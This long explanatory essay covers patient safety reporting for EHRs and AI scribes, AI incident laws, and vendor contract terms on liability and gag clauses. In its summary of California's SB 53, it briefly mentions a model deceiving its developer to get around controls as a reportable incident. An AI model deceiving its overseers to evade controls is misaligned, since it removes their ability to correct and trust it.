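The committee thought mandatory reporting by users was impractical because the events would be too numerous and complicated. It suggested making voluntary reporting easier, for example with a button on the EHR screen.

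The investigating body would resemble the NTSB. It would publish its findings and make recommendations to HHS, but it could not punish anyone or force changes to a product. The committee considered existing agencies for the job and rejected each one. The FDA, for instance, would be investigating events involving companies it also oversees, and ONC might lack the clinical expertise.

One of the committee's examples shows why an outside investigator could help. An EHR lets a doctor type up to 125 characters of notes with a prescription, but the pharmacy's software accepts only 100, so the end of a longer note is cut off. Each product works as its vendor intended, and a hospital that sees one badly filled prescription may blame the pharmacist. An investigator with similar reports from several hospitals would be more likely to find the mismatch.

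The comparison with the NTSB is imperfect because airliner crashes are obvious, whereas a health IT investigator would depend on people noticing that software had contributed to an injury. The committee didn't claim to have solved this problem. It cited a study in which a third of hospital admissions involved an adverse event, and hospitals' own reporting systems had picked up only 1% of those events.

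The committee also disagreed about regulation. According to the Institute of Medicine, one member wanted the FDA to regulate health IT immediately, in the same class as the riskiest medical devices.

### From investigating body to safety center

The federal government chose a milder approach. In April 2014 the FDA, ONC and the Federal Communications Commission proposed a Health IT Safety Center, a partnership of government and industry that would bring people together to discuss safety problems. ONC asked Congress for $5 million to start it.

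Congress did not fund the Health IT Safety Center. Health Data Management's *Lack of Funds from Congress Leaves Health IT Safety Center in Limbo* reports that in a January 2015 memo to a House committee, the Congressional Research Service doubted whether ONC had legal authority to create the center, even as an information clearinghouse. Andrew Gettinger, who ran ONC's safety office, replied that the Service had overlooked some of ONC's powers and that critics wrongly thought the center would be a regulator.

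ONC had meanwhile hired RTI International, a research institute, to plan the center with a task force of vendors, clinicians, patient advocates and officials. RTI's *Health IT Safety Center Roadmap* (2015) put the full cost at $17.8 million to $20.6 million over five years. Even the higher figure is about 0.06% of what the Congressional Budget Office had expected the HITECH payments to add to federal health spending.

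In January 2016, Gettinger (2016) was still describing the project, by then called a collaborative, as "prospective". It seems never to have opened.

The agencies, not Congress, dropped the idea of an investigator, which the Institute of Medicine had asked for. Under limits set by ONC and AHRQ, the planned center could not investigate events, conduct surveillance or collect data directly. It would have reviewed other people's evidence, tested possible solutions and offered training. The center was cheap and might have been useful, but it would not have found the pharmacy software that cut off instructions unless someone else had found it first.

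### Why reports mislead

*Computerized prescriber order entry-related patient safety reports* (Amato, Salazar and colleagues, 2017) illustrates what reports can and cannot show. The researchers collected 2,522 reports of medication-ordering errors from six sites. Two pharmacists read each report and decided whether computerized prescriber order entry (CPOE) was involved.

They judged that 1,308 of the errors (52%) were related to CPOE. The software had actively contributed to 171 of these, or about 7% of all the reports. In the other 1,137, it had only failed to stop an error that a better system might have prevented. The most common problems included orders that went to the wrong place, wrong doses and duplicate orders.

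Specialists had already selected the 1,308 reports as related to the software, but the reports varied so much in format and quality that Amato and colleagues could assign a cause in only 403 (31%). For the rest, a hospital would know something had gone wrong with an order but not what to fix.

Staff often don't connect an error with the software, which is partly why Howe and colleagues found so few reports that blamed an EHR's usability. Language models make this problem worse. Once a doctor has signed an AI scribe's draft, a false statement in it looks like her own mistake. A month later, she may even believe it was, unless she remembers the conversation the note describes.

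Reports also give no rate of error, because nobody knows how many times people used the product without reporting anything. The following figures are invented:

| | Scribe A | Scribe B |
|---|---|---|
| Error reports | 40 | 10 |
| Notes written | 2,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Reports per 100,000 notes | 2 | 10 |
| Share of errors that users report | 1% | 10% |
| Errors per 100,000 notes | 200 | 100 |

Scribe A looks worse by number of reports and better by reports per note. But it actually makes more errors per note, and its users report few of them. In practice, a hospital would usually have only the first row. A rise in reports after a hospital trains its staff to look for AI errors could likewise be good news, because staff may be reporting a larger share of the errors.

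### Reporting AI errors in hospitals

MedStar Health now lets staff flag possible AI problems in its ordinary safety reporting system. Raj Ratwani, who directs its human factors center and led several of the usability studies, called this "a weak solution" at an event covered in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026). He expects it to miss most problems because staff may blame something other than the AI. MedStar is keeping the option as an immediate precaution while it develops a recurring test of its AI tools, similar to Leapfrog's test of order entry.

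Duke Health is introducing a similar flag. It also has an inbox for problems that don't threaten safety, and it brings in clinicians who understand AI to help review events. This should improve the analysis of flagged events, but it can't help with events that no one flags. Duke could reduce the attribution problem by having the software automatically mark each report when an AI tool had contributed to the patient's chart. Reviewers would then have to sort through many reports in which the AI played no part, but they would no longer depend on a busy nurse to guess whether it was involved.

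Problems that may affect more than one hospital can go to ECRI's Problem Reporting Network, which has taken reports about medical devices and other technology since 1972. In August 2026 ECRI extended it to AI errors, including near misses. Reporting is free and confidential. ECRI's clinicians and engineers investigate each submission and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a wider risk, ECRI can warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators.

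ECRI is the closest thing American health care has to the body that the Institute of Medicine recommended, but it is a private nonprofit and reporting to it is voluntary. If a vendor declines to say which model version produced a note, ECRI lacks a federal investigator's authority to press for an answer.

A hospital can also investigate for itself. Many hold morbidity and mortality conferences, at which doctors go through a death or complication to learn from it without assigning blame. Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, propose a version for AI failures:

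1. A clinician, an audit or a monitoring system identifies an error or near miss.
2. Someone records what the AI received and produced, what it should have produced, what the user did next, and the actual or possible harm.
3. Staff save the evidence, including the model version and logs if they can get them.
4. A group of clinicians, safety staff and technical experts works out where the risk arose and how it reached the patient's care.
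5. The group assigns a fix, with a named person responsible and a date for checking it.

In the methotrexate case, the group might find that the scribe mistranscribed what the doctor said, that the review screen showed the drug's name more clearly than its frequency, and that the second doctor copied the dose without checking the previous prescription. The group could add an automatic warning whenever a note lists methotrexate as a daily drug, which would also catch the error if a human made it.

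Under the proposal, missing logs count as a finding in themselves. If a hospital can't determine which model wrote a note, it should fix that gap before the next event.

There is little evidence so far that the method works. Mui and colleagues tried it on five illustrative cases, and two reviewers agreed on all 20 classifications. The reviewers' initials match those of two of the paper's four authors, so their agreement is unsurprising. A better test would have several hospitals use the method on real incidents, then check whether the resulting fixes prevented similar errors.

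### What AI incident laws cover

Governments have started to require incident reports from AI companies, but mainly for much more serious events. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main laws.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, but not near misses. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers must report infrastructure disruptions within two days, deaths within ten days and most other incidents within 15 days.

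California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers:

- death or injury resulting from theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or from tampering with them
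- death or injury because a developer lost control of a model
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, except in a test designed to provoke such deception

The last of these can apply before anyone is hurt. The final 2026 version of New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition. An earlier version tied incidents to harm on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

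Most workplace errors fall outside all three laws. None would require a report about a false drug allergy that a nurse caught, a made-up case in a legal brief, or an agent that emailed one client's contract to another client, unless the consequences were unusually severe. The EU law has the widest reach, since it could cover a hiring tool that illegally discriminated against applicants, but many office assistants and scribes may not count as high-risk systems under it.

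The state laws also put the duty on the company that developed the underlying model. If a hospital buys a scribe from a small vendor that uses another company's model, the model's developer may never hear about the methotrexate error.

These laws reasonably focus on disasters, because a state office could not handle reports of every wrong dose and bad citation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) suggests that existing regulators could often act on what an adverse event system uncovers. A health regulator or a patient safety organization is a more sensible recipient for reports of ordinary errors than an office set up to watch for catastrophes.

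It is too early to know how well companies will comply. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined 480 incidents from a public database and found no sign of formal reporting in 82.9% of those serious enough to fall under the EU's rule. This figure is weak evidence about compliance because some of the incidents, which date from 2020 onwards, happened before the law existed, and because the researchers searched public accounts for keywords, which would miss a confidential report to a regulator.

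They also found that when an organization had detected an incident itself, it was about 17 times as likely to at least partly meet the EU's monitoring requirement. But their measure of monitoring included how the incident was detected, so the result is partly circular. More usefully, they found that organizations had detected only 24 of the 480 incidents (5%) through their own monitoring. Users, journalists and other outsiders had revealed the rest. A public database will miss many problems that companies find and fix quietly, so the true share of incidents that organizations detect themselves is probably higher.

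### Who would learn about the methotrexate error

| Where someone reports it | Who learns of the near miss | If the patient had died |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere beyond the pharmacist's call | The pharmacist and the second doctor | The patient's family and doctors, who may not suspect the scribe |
| The hospital's reporting system | Safety staff, and the AI team if someone flags the scribe | Also a state agency, if state rules require it |
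| A patient safety organization | Its analysts, and other hospitals if they see a pattern | The same |
| ECRI's network | ECRI and the person who reported it, and others if ECRI issues a warning | The same |
| An AI failure review | The review group and whoever must make the fix | The same |
| The scribe's vendor | The vendor, and other customers if it tells them | The same |
| EU authorities | Nobody, because no harm occurred | A regulator within ten days, if the scribe is high-risk |
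| California or New York | Nobody | Almost certainly nobody |
| A public AI incident database | Anyone who reads it, if someone submits the case | The same, with press coverage more likely |

The first row is the most likely. The doctor who signed the faulty note may not hear about the error, since the pharmacist called her colleague. The vendor will find out only if someone compares the note with the original conversation, suspects the scribe and reports the error.

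Even a common fault could go unnoticed. Suppose the scribe makes this error in 200 signed notes across the country. If staff connect one in ten of them to the scribe and report half of those, they will file ten reports. If the hospitals belong to ten different patient safety organizations, each organization may receive only one report, which would look like an isolated error. This is a good reason to send AI reports to one place, or at least to share them in a common format that includes the product and version.

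### Is reporting worth the work?

Many clinicians think reporting takes up time and changes nothing, and some evidence supports them. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that hospitals investigated few of the events they recorded, and that even fewer led to improvements. Nurses' time would be better spent with patients than on reports their hospital won't read.

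The reporting workload could also become unmanageable with language models. A clinic with 53 seriously flawed drafts a week, as in the earlier example, would spend almost nine hours a week reporting them at ten minutes each. Most of those reports would repeat what the clinic already knew.

But reports can catch errors that other methods miss. A test finds only the kinds of error its designers thought of. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Reports of software errors may also be more useful than reports of most other medical errors. Correcting a nurse who misread a label helps her own patients, whereas fixing an AI scribe's error can help every clinic that uses the scribe.

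People may report more safety events when they see results. The Department of Veterans Affairs ran two confidential reporting systems for about ten years. The internal one included planning fixes and tracking whether they worked, while the external one, run with NASA, did not. The internal system received more than 1,000 times as many reports. The comparison is unfair because the external system was meant as a backup for staff who didn't trust the internal one, but the Institute of Medicine also thought that reporters who hear nothing back eventually stop reporting.

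Deployers should ask for fewer reports and do more with each one. When a clinician corrects a draft before signing it, the software can record the change without a report. Staff should report errors that got past review, errors that could have caused serious harm, and kinds of error they haven't seen before. A button beside the note could save the draft, the signed version, the model version and, where the patient has agreed, the relevant part of the recording. The clinician would then only need to add a sentence about what was wrong.

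The records have to still exist when somebody reports an error. A clinic that deletes recordings once the doctor signs the note could not have found out what she said about methotrexate a month earlier. Keeping recordings longer creates a privacy risk, so a clinic might keep them for a few months and restrict access to people investigating a reported error. The clinic would also need the vendor to disclose the model version, which none of the three vendors in Fox's audit did, and a contract that lets the clinic share its findings with the vendor's other customers.

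## Contract terms on liability and on speaking about defects

When a clinic traces a wrong methotrexate dose to its ambient scribe, its contract with the vendor affects whether it can warn the vendor's other customers and who pays if the error injured the patient. EHR vendors' standard contracts were bad for customers in both respects. Regulators have since limited what vendors can stop customers from saying, but they have mostly left the liability terms alone.

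### Four clauses and what each one does

Under a hold-harmless clause, the customer agrees to cover specified losses or not to hold the vendor responsible for them. ONC's *EHR Contracts Untangled* (2016), a guide that lawyers wrote for hospitals and clinics, describes several versions. In the broadest, the customer covers the vendor's losses even when the customer did nothing wrong. Another concerns claims by injured patients, and in many vendors' standard contracts it applied even when the software had caused the injury.

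A liability cap limits how much the vendor can owe the customer. The contract usually also excludes indirect losses, such as lost profits or damage to the hospital's reputation.

A warranty disclaimer limits the vendor's promises to those written into the contract. A hospital that chose a product because of a demonstration may then have no claim if the installed system can't do what the salesperson showed.

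A nondisclosure clause, which critics call a gag clause, restricts what the customer may say or show about the product. It doesn't determine who pays when a patient is injured, but it can make it harder for the patient to prove that the software was at fault.

When a hospital agrees to a hold-harmless clause, a patient can usually still sue the vendor, because she never signed the contract. The hospital then has to reimburse the vendor. People sometimes exaggerate the clause's effect. In 2010 The Health Care Blog told readers that under such a clause, a hospital facing a malpractice suit cannot sue the vendor, and that the vendor cannot be a co-defendant. The second claim is too strong.

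### A $4 million loss

In a hypothetical example from ONC's guide, an EHR that translates doctors' diagnoses into billing codes wrongly records diabetes as diabetes with kidney failure. The hospital reports the error, but the vendor waits for a routine update to fix it and leaves the old diagnoses uncorrected. Patients could get the wrong treatment, and the government could accuse the hospital of false billing.

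Suppose an error like this costs the hospital $4 million, the vendor is entirely at fault, and the hospital pays $500,000 a year in fees. The guide includes a typical vendor-friendly cap, as an example of what to avoid, that limits the vendor's liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Under that cap, the hospital would recover at most $500,000 and have to cover the remaining $3.5 million itself.

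Small differences in the wording can make the result better or much worse:

| Cap on the vendor's liability | Most the hospital recovers | Loss it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4,000,000 | $0 |
| Three years' fees | $1,500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| One year's fees | $500,000 | $3,500,000 |
| One year's fees for the faulty module, which costs $60,000 a year | $60,000 | $3,940,000 |
| Fees paid so far, one month after launch, with monthly billing | $41,667 | $3,958,333 |

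The fourth row is realistic because the cap in the guide's example is based only on fees for the particular software or service that failed. The last row is the most perverse because a hospital that pays monthly has the least protection just after launch, when staff are still learning the system and nobody has found its faults.

Caps also tend to be cumulative, so once the hospital has recovered $500,000 under the contract, it may get nothing for a second failure. The exclusion of indirect losses can reduce the payment further. If only $300,000 of the $4 million counted as direct costs, such as buying replacement software, the hospital would recover $300,000, which is less than the cap.

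If injured patients instead won the $4 million from the vendor, a hold-harmless clause covering patients' claims could make the hospital reimburse the vendor for all of it, plus legal costs. The cap would not limit this amount, because the one in the guide protects only the vendor. The hospital's insurer might not cover it either, because many policies exclude liability that the policyholder has only because it agreed to it in a contract.

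### The trained clinician as a safeguard

In March 2009, a month after Congress passed the HITECH Act, Ross Koppel, who had led the Philadelphia study of order entry, and the software designer David Kreda criticized these terms in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. According to Penn Medicine, the health system of Koppel's university, they argued that vendors were virtually "liability-free" even when their products contributed to harm and clinicians had followed their instructions exactly.

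Vendors relied on a legal idea called the learned intermediary. They reasoned that software companies cannot practice medicine, while the doctors, nurses and pharmacists who use the software are trained to recognize medical mistakes. Because these clinicians stand between the software and the patient, vendors considered them responsible for catching the software's errors.

Koppel and Kreda replied that clinicians cannot foresee some of these errors. They described software that confused kilograms with pounds when calculating doses by weight, and software that wrongly removed warnings about fatal drug allergies. In another case, a trauma team noticed that a program had miscalculated the pressure inside patients' skulls. If the team had missed the error, the hospital would have been responsible for the harm.

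The learned intermediary idea comes from lawsuits over prescription drugs, in which a drug company can generally rely on the doctor's judgment only if it gave the doctor an adequate warning about the drug's risks. A doctor whose software has silently dropped an allergy warning has not been told about the fault, and she may even take the absence of a warning as evidence that the drug is safe. Nondisclosure clauses weaken the vendors' argument further, because they can stop another hospital from telling her about the fault.

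The argument is stronger for errors that a competent clinician would notice, such as an absurd dose on a screen she has to read anyway. Koppel and Kreda accepted that vendors should not pay when users misuse the software or when the problem depends on unforeseeable medical circumstances. They also wanted to preserve vendors' incentives to innovate. Their proposals included having medical associations reject blanket hold-harmless clauses, giving the bodies that inspect hospitals some power over contract terms, and lobbying Congress to recognize vendors' responsibility for safety, much as it had with carmakers and seat belts.

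The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), a professional society for people who work on health information systems, appointed a task force on the subject. Its position paper, which appeared online in late 2010, called hold-harmless clauses unethical, according to *Hold harmless clauses in health care IT contracts* (Aller and Weiner, 2011). The task force accepted that vendors' concerns about liability and intellectual property could be valid, but held that "patient safety should trump all other values", according to AMIA's summary. It also recommended contract language that made vendors and customers jointly responsible for a successful installation, according to HealthExec's *AMIA issues new recommendations for health IT vendors, customers*.

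The association could not make vendors follow any of this, and the clauses remained in use. According to a summary by the law firm King & Spalding, ONC warned in a 2013 guide that many vendors' contracts still held customers responsible for all injuries caused by the EHR, including those due to bugs. ONC repeated the warning in 2016.

Neither guide counted contracts, so the evidence supports nothing more precise than "many." Both described vendors' standard forms, and large hospital systems could often negotiate better terms, though small clinics usually could not. According to Crowell & Moring's *Don't Sign That Yet!* (2016), many providers had signed quickly to comply with Meaningful Use and may not have considered these issues properly. If so, the subsidy deadlines weakened customers' bargaining position as well as limiting their choice of product.

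### Restrictions on discussing defects

The best-known evidence on nondisclosure clauses comes from Politico, which obtained 11 contracts from health care providers in three states in 2015. The contracts were with six major vendors, including Epic, Cerner and eClinicalWorks, which later settled the federal case over its certification. MedCity News reported that all but one had a clause that could keep large amounts of information from the public. Los Angeles County's contract with Cerner, for example, classed designs, displays and manuals as confidential.

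Vendors said the clauses mainly protected their intellectual property. This concern is legitimate, since a competitor could learn from detailed screenshots. But an order screen that confuses doctors also counts as a "display", and a researcher can hardly explain what is wrong with it without showing it.

Eleven contracts are a small sample, and Politico did not choose them at random. A broad clause also doesn't prove that a vendor ever enforced it, though it may have deterred reporting without being enforced. A lawyer for a large New England health system told Politico that the language discouraged reporting, and David Classen, a co-author of the Institute of Medicine's report on health IT safety, said insiders regarded confidentiality and intellectual property clauses as the biggest barriers to reporting harm.

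ONC heard complaints that some providers, after telling a vendor about a major defect, had to sign an agreement not to reveal that the defect existed. *Assessing the Status Quo of EHR Accessibility, Usability, and Knowledge Dissemination*, a 2018 article, quotes a senior physician at a Midwestern medical center whose vendor asked to approve every screenshot before publication. The vendor had written rules on screenshots, but the physician was not allowed to share them.

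ONC's 2016 guide offered model language to replace these terms. It would require the vendor to tell customers promptly about defects that might affect care and to help investigate deaths and injuries. It would also let customers share their experience with other users, report hazards to safety bodies and publish research. The guide was advisory, so vendors could refuse the model language.

### The Cures Act rule

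Congress gave ONC more power in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Since June 30, 2020, vendors of certified EHRs have had to follow a rule on communications as a condition of certification. ONC (2022) describes gag clauses in vendors' contracts as one of the rule's targets.

*§ 170.403 Communications*, in the eCFR, protects communication about six subjects: usability, interoperability, security, users' experiences, the vendor's business practices for exchanging data, and how people have used the product. The degree of protection depends on the audience and the purpose.

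| What a hospital wants to do | What the vendor may restrict |
|---|---|
| Report a hazard to a government agency, accreditor or patient safety organization | Nothing, even if the report contains confidential information |
| Tell ONC that the vendor has broken a certification rule | Nothing |
| Describe a confusing screen to another hospital | Only specified matters, such as valid intellectual property |
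| Publish a screenshot of that screen | Alterations, and more images than the point requires |
| Reveal parts of the software that users never see | The vendor may forbid it |
| Discuss a product it is testing before release | The vendor may forbid it until release |

The vendor cannot use an intellectual property clause to block a screenshot that copyright law allows as fair use. It also cannot enforce an old contract term that breaks the rule, and must remove the term when it next renews or changes the contract.

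This is a real improvement, but it covers only speech. A vendor can comply fully and still make the hospital pay for injuries its software caused. The rule also applies only to developers in ONC's certification program. It does not cover companies that sell ambient scribes or access to a language model but no certified software, so their customers have only the rights in their contracts.

The text above was in force in August 2026. ONC's final rule of October 2026 also covers the conditions that vendors must meet, so a hospital relying on a particular provision after the changes take effect should check the new wording.

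### Why screenshots did not become more common

Bapna, Miller and Ratwani (2023), in *Electronic health record "gag clauses" and the prevalence of screenshots*, looked for an effect of the rule in medical journals. They checked whether American articles on EHR usability and safety included screenshots of design or technical problems. They found such screenshots in 6 of 79 articles from 2015 to 2019 (7.6%) and in 3 of 40 from 2020 to April 2023 (7.5%).

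Bapna and colleagues suggest that authors and journals may not understand the rule, or may fear retaliation. A hospital depends on its vendor for fixes and upgrades, so it may not want to embarrass the vendor even when the law allows it. This seems plausible to me for any customer that would need years to switch products, but the researchers did not ask authors why they had left out screenshots.

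The numbers are also too small to show that the rule failed. Even if the true share of articles with screenshots had doubled, the chance of finding three or fewer among 40 would have been about one in eight. Some of the later articles were probably written under the old contracts, and the later period includes the first half of 2020, before the rule applied.

The American Medical Association's *Can physicians openly discuss EHR issues?* (2025) stresses another of the study's findings, that the share of articles that lacked a screenshot but would have benefited from one nearly doubled, from 8 of 79 to 8 of 40. This change could easily be due to chance. The study also does not cover confidential reports to patient safety organizations, which the rule protects most strongly and which may matter more for safety. Changing the contracts does not seem to have produced an obvious surge in published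 evidence. Five years after the rule took effect, the association still thought it necessary to tell physicians that they could discuss EHR problems openly.

### Veterans Affairs and Oracle Health

The Department of Veterans Affairs had far more bargaining power than an ordinary hospital. In 2018 it signed a contract worth up to $10 billion with Cerner, which Oracle bought in 2022 and renamed Oracle Health. The first hospital, in Spokane, Washington, switched to the new EHR in October 2020.

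In July 2022 the department's inspector general reported that the system had failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders for care in Spokane. When the software could not match an order to a destination, it put the order in an "unknown queue" that clinicians did not know existed. It did not alert doctors that their orders for scans or follow-up appointments had not been delivered. The department's own reviewers linked the queue to 149 cases of patient harm.

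A later report concerned a veteran in Columbus, Ohio, who missed a mental health appointment. Because of a scheduling error in the system, staff did not receive the usual prompt to rebook him, and he died of an overdose about seven weeks later. The inspector general concluded that the error and inadequate care by staff had both contributed to his death.

The department stopped further installations in April 2023 and renegotiated the contract the following month. It replaced a five-year term with five one-year terms, which gave it a chance to leave each year. Oracle also agreed to larger financial credits if it missed targets on, for example, outages, response to users' problems and data exchange with other systems. In 2025 the department announced that it would resume installations at four Michigan hospitals in April 2026 and bring 13 sites onto the system that year.

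Performance credits are better than a promise without a penalty, but they cover only what the contract measures. The system in Spokane was running when it lost the orders, so an uptime target would not have caught the fault. The share of test orders that reached the right department would have been a better measure. ONC's guide also warns that credits are often the customer's only remedy for a missed target. The option to leave each year is probably worth more than the credits, although it becomes harder to use with each hospital that switches to the system.

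### What language model vendors promise

The standard business terms that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud published in 2025 resembled the EHR contracts. All three companies generally capped liability at the fees the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, and none promised that the model's answers would be accurate. Anthropic's terms made the customer responsible for deciding whether an output suited its purpose and whether a human should review it, which is close to the learned intermediary argument.

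All three companies were more generous about copyright, agreeing, with conditions, to defend business customers against claims that the model's output infringed someone's intellectual property. This protects a hospital if a publisher sues over a paragraph in a leaflet, but it doesn't cover claims that the leaflet gave the wrong dose.

Google's terms for developers using its Gemini models went further and prohibited use in clinical practice. A company that ignored this term would be unlikely to recover anything from Google after an injury. A hospital buying a scribe should therefore ask which model it uses and whether that model's terms allow clinical use.

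The three vendors' terms restricted the publication of test results less than the old EHR contracts did. Google Cloud let customers publish benchmark results if they included enough detail for others to repeat the test and allowed Google to test the customers' own products in return. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms had no comparable benchmark clause, though both protected confidential information. Vendors revise these terms often and large customers negotiate their own, so a deployer should read the current version before relying on this summary.

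Caps based on fees work especially badly for language models because the fees can be tiny compared with the possible harm. Suppose each contract caps liability at one year's fees. A hospital pays a scribe vendor $500,000 a year, and the vendor pays a model developer $20,000 to generate that hospital's notes. If the model causes a $4 million loss, the hospital recovers at most $500,000 from the vendor, which recovers at most $20,000 from the developer for that customer's usage. The developer, which is best able to correct the model, bears at most 0.5% of the loss. Under the $1 offers to federal agencies, the same cap would be $1, unless the agency had negotiated different terms.

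### Product liability law

A contract binds only the parties that sign it, so legislators can protect patients without rewriting every contract. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

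Several of its provisions bear directly on the disputes over EHRs:

- A manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person.
- Its liability to that person does not shrink because someone else, such as a doctor, also made a mistake.
- A court can order it to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses.
- It can be liable for a defect that arises from an update under its control.

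If a patient in Ireland took methotrexate daily because of a scribe's error, the vendor could not defeat her claim just by pointing out that a doctor had signed the note. She would still have to show that the scribe was defective, and a court might not consider every wrong word a defect in a product sold for drafting.

The directive does much less for hospitals. It lets people claim compensation for death, injury, damage to their property and loss of personal data, but does not cover a company's business losses. A hospital that loses $4 million on wrong billing codes would still depend on its contract to recover the money. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but abandoned it in 2025.

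Two US Senate bills from 2025 would change AI developers' liability in opposite ways. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from many lawsuits when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their product to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about the model's design, testing and limits. This is the learned intermediary argument again, but with the missing condition that the developer must first warn the professional. The doctor would still be responsible for errors that no published description would help her spot in a particular note.

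The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would instead let injured people sue developers under federal product liability rules. It would restrict contract terms that limit a developer's responsibility. A deployer could also be liable if it substantially changed the product or deliberately misused it.

### Who should pay?

ONC's guide recommends assigning each risk to the party with the most control over it. The usual economic argument is that the party that can prevent a loss most cheaply will do so only if it bears the loss.

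Suppose a vendor has 100 hospital customers, and a software fault gives each a 1% chance per year of losing $4 million. Extra testing would prevent these losses and cost the vendor $1 million a year. If the contracts cap liability at $500,000 per customer, the vendor expects to pay out $500,000 a year, so it saves money by skipping the tests. Without the cap, it expects to pay $4 million a year and will do the testing. The testing costs $10,000 per customer per year and prevents an expected loss of $40,000.

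Vendors object that they would have to charge much more without caps. A hospital can test this by asking for the price with the cap removed, as ONC suggests. In this example, even a vendor that did no extra testing would need only about $35,000 more per customer, or 7% of the fee, to cover the added risk. Real losses are harder to predict, and a vendor might add a large margin for uncertainty. One bad fault could also bankrupt a small vendor, making unlimited liability worth little to the hospital. The hospital can reduce this problem by requiring the vendor to carry insurance, though that may favor large vendors over new ones.

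The more serious objection to holding vendors liable is that many failures come from how customers configure the software. As the Leapfrog scores showed, hospitals can differ widely in safety even with the same EHR and drug database. If a hospital turns off its kidney warnings, the vendor may not know and should not pay for the result. Making the vendor pay would also give the hospital less reason to test its own settings.

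Several factors can contribute to a patient's injury. This is a good argument against making vendors pay for everything, but a poor one for hold-harmless clauses, which make the customer pay for everything. Vendors have argued that the provider should be solely responsible because it is too difficult to work out how much each factor contributed. The same difficulty would justify making the vendor solely responsible. Courts regularly divide blame between several parties, and ONC notes that most would do so here if the contract had no terms on liability.

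ONC's model clause makes each side cover the consequences of its own negligence. That is fair, but it achieves little if the contract keeps a low cap on the vendor's liability. If a court found the vendor half responsible for the $4 million loss, its share would be $2 million, but the cap would reduce that to $500,000. The vendor would owe the same $500,000 for any share of fault above 12.5%. A hospital with limited bargaining power should probably negotiate the cap first, either by excluding patient injuries from it or by basing it on the size of a plausible loss.

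For language models, control is split in more places. The vendor decides when to replace the model, so it should pay when a hospital's tested setup fails after an unannounced change. The hospital should pay for failures that result when it rewrites the model's instructions or connects the wrong documents without testing the result. Liability is harder to assign for errors in text that a clinician signed. She should have caught a nonsensical drug name, but she could hardly have noticed that a summary left out an allergy.

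A contract could therefore let the vendor rely on clinicians' review only for the kinds of error that clinicians caught in a realistic test. When evidence is missing, the contract could assign the disputed part of the loss to the vendor if it cannot identify which model version wrote the note, or to the hospital if it has deleted its own logs or skipped its tests.

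## How far the comparison between health records and language models holds

People who bring up EHRs in debates about AI often leave most of their argument unstated. Cosgriff, Stone and colleagues (2020), in *The clinical artificial intelligence department*, opened by asking whether AI would overtake the EHR as medicine's most disappointing technology. Written out, the argument from analogy goes like this:

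1. The EHR rollout had certain features. Hospitals and doctors bought quickly, the government rewarded use rather than benefit, certification did not test the installed system, and contracts put most of the risk on customers.
2. Those features contributed to the rollout's failures.
3. The deployment of language models shares those features.
4. So language models will probably fail in similar ways, and similar remedies should help.

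### Was the rollout as critics describe it?

Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former president of the American Medical Association, has warned AI developers against repeating the EHR's mistakes. He said the "fundamental mistake" was the lack of a physician's voice throughout design, development and deployment (Robeznieks, *In the push for AI in health care, avoid EHR rollout mistakes*). He had recently seen a surgery resident help an 81-year-old patient sit up and lean over her gurney to sign a consent form on a computer cart, when a signature pad would have been much easier.

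Ehrenfeld's claim is partly right. Most of the vendors in Ratwani's review of usability reports had tested their products on at least one physician, so physicians weren't entirely absent. But the vendors tested finished products, when it was late to change much. The consent form also looks like a problem with the hospital's equipment and workflow, which a physician at the vendor might not have prevented.

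It is more useful to compare health records and language models one feature at a time than to ask whether they are alike overall, because the overall answer depends on which feature of the health records rollout a person thinks mattered most. Someone who thinks it was federal money will conclude that AI is different, but AI may seem the same to someone who thinks it was the neglect of physicians.

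### Other explanations for the EHR's failures

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, covered the move from paper to EHRs in his 2015 book *The Digital Doctor*. He now compares EHRs with AI in a new book and in interviews, and he mostly blames the problems with EHRs on things other than the subsidy.

In Tradeoffs' *We Can't Afford All These Humans* (2026), Wachter describes EHRs as "big digital storage cabinets". Much of what doctors know about a patient is in written notes, which software could not interpret. Hospitals also expected the software to improve care without reorganizing the work around it. Wachter says that reorganization often takes a decade or two. Until recently, perhaps 20 of UCSF's roughly 30,000 staff analyzed its data. The Atlanta Braves baseball team has about 20 analysts on a staff of 500, a share that would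 give UCSF about 1,200.

In KFF's *AI* (2026), a podcast interview, Wachter blames outsiders more than the software itself. Once records were electronic, insurers, quality assessors and malpractice lawyers could see what doctors were doing and demand more documentation.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If the main problem was software that couldn't read notes, language models solve much of it. If the main problem was that hospitals failed to reorganize their work, they could easily fail again. Brynjolfsson and Wachter (2023), in *Will Generative Artificial Intelligence Deliver on Its Promise in Health Care?*, describe a "productivity paradox" in which technologies with many uses often take years to deliver the benefits people expected. They think the delay may be shorter for generative AI. Wachter's reasons include that it is easy to use, that it needs little new hardware,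 and that clinicians already do much of their work on computers (Colliver, 2023, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Transform Health Care*).

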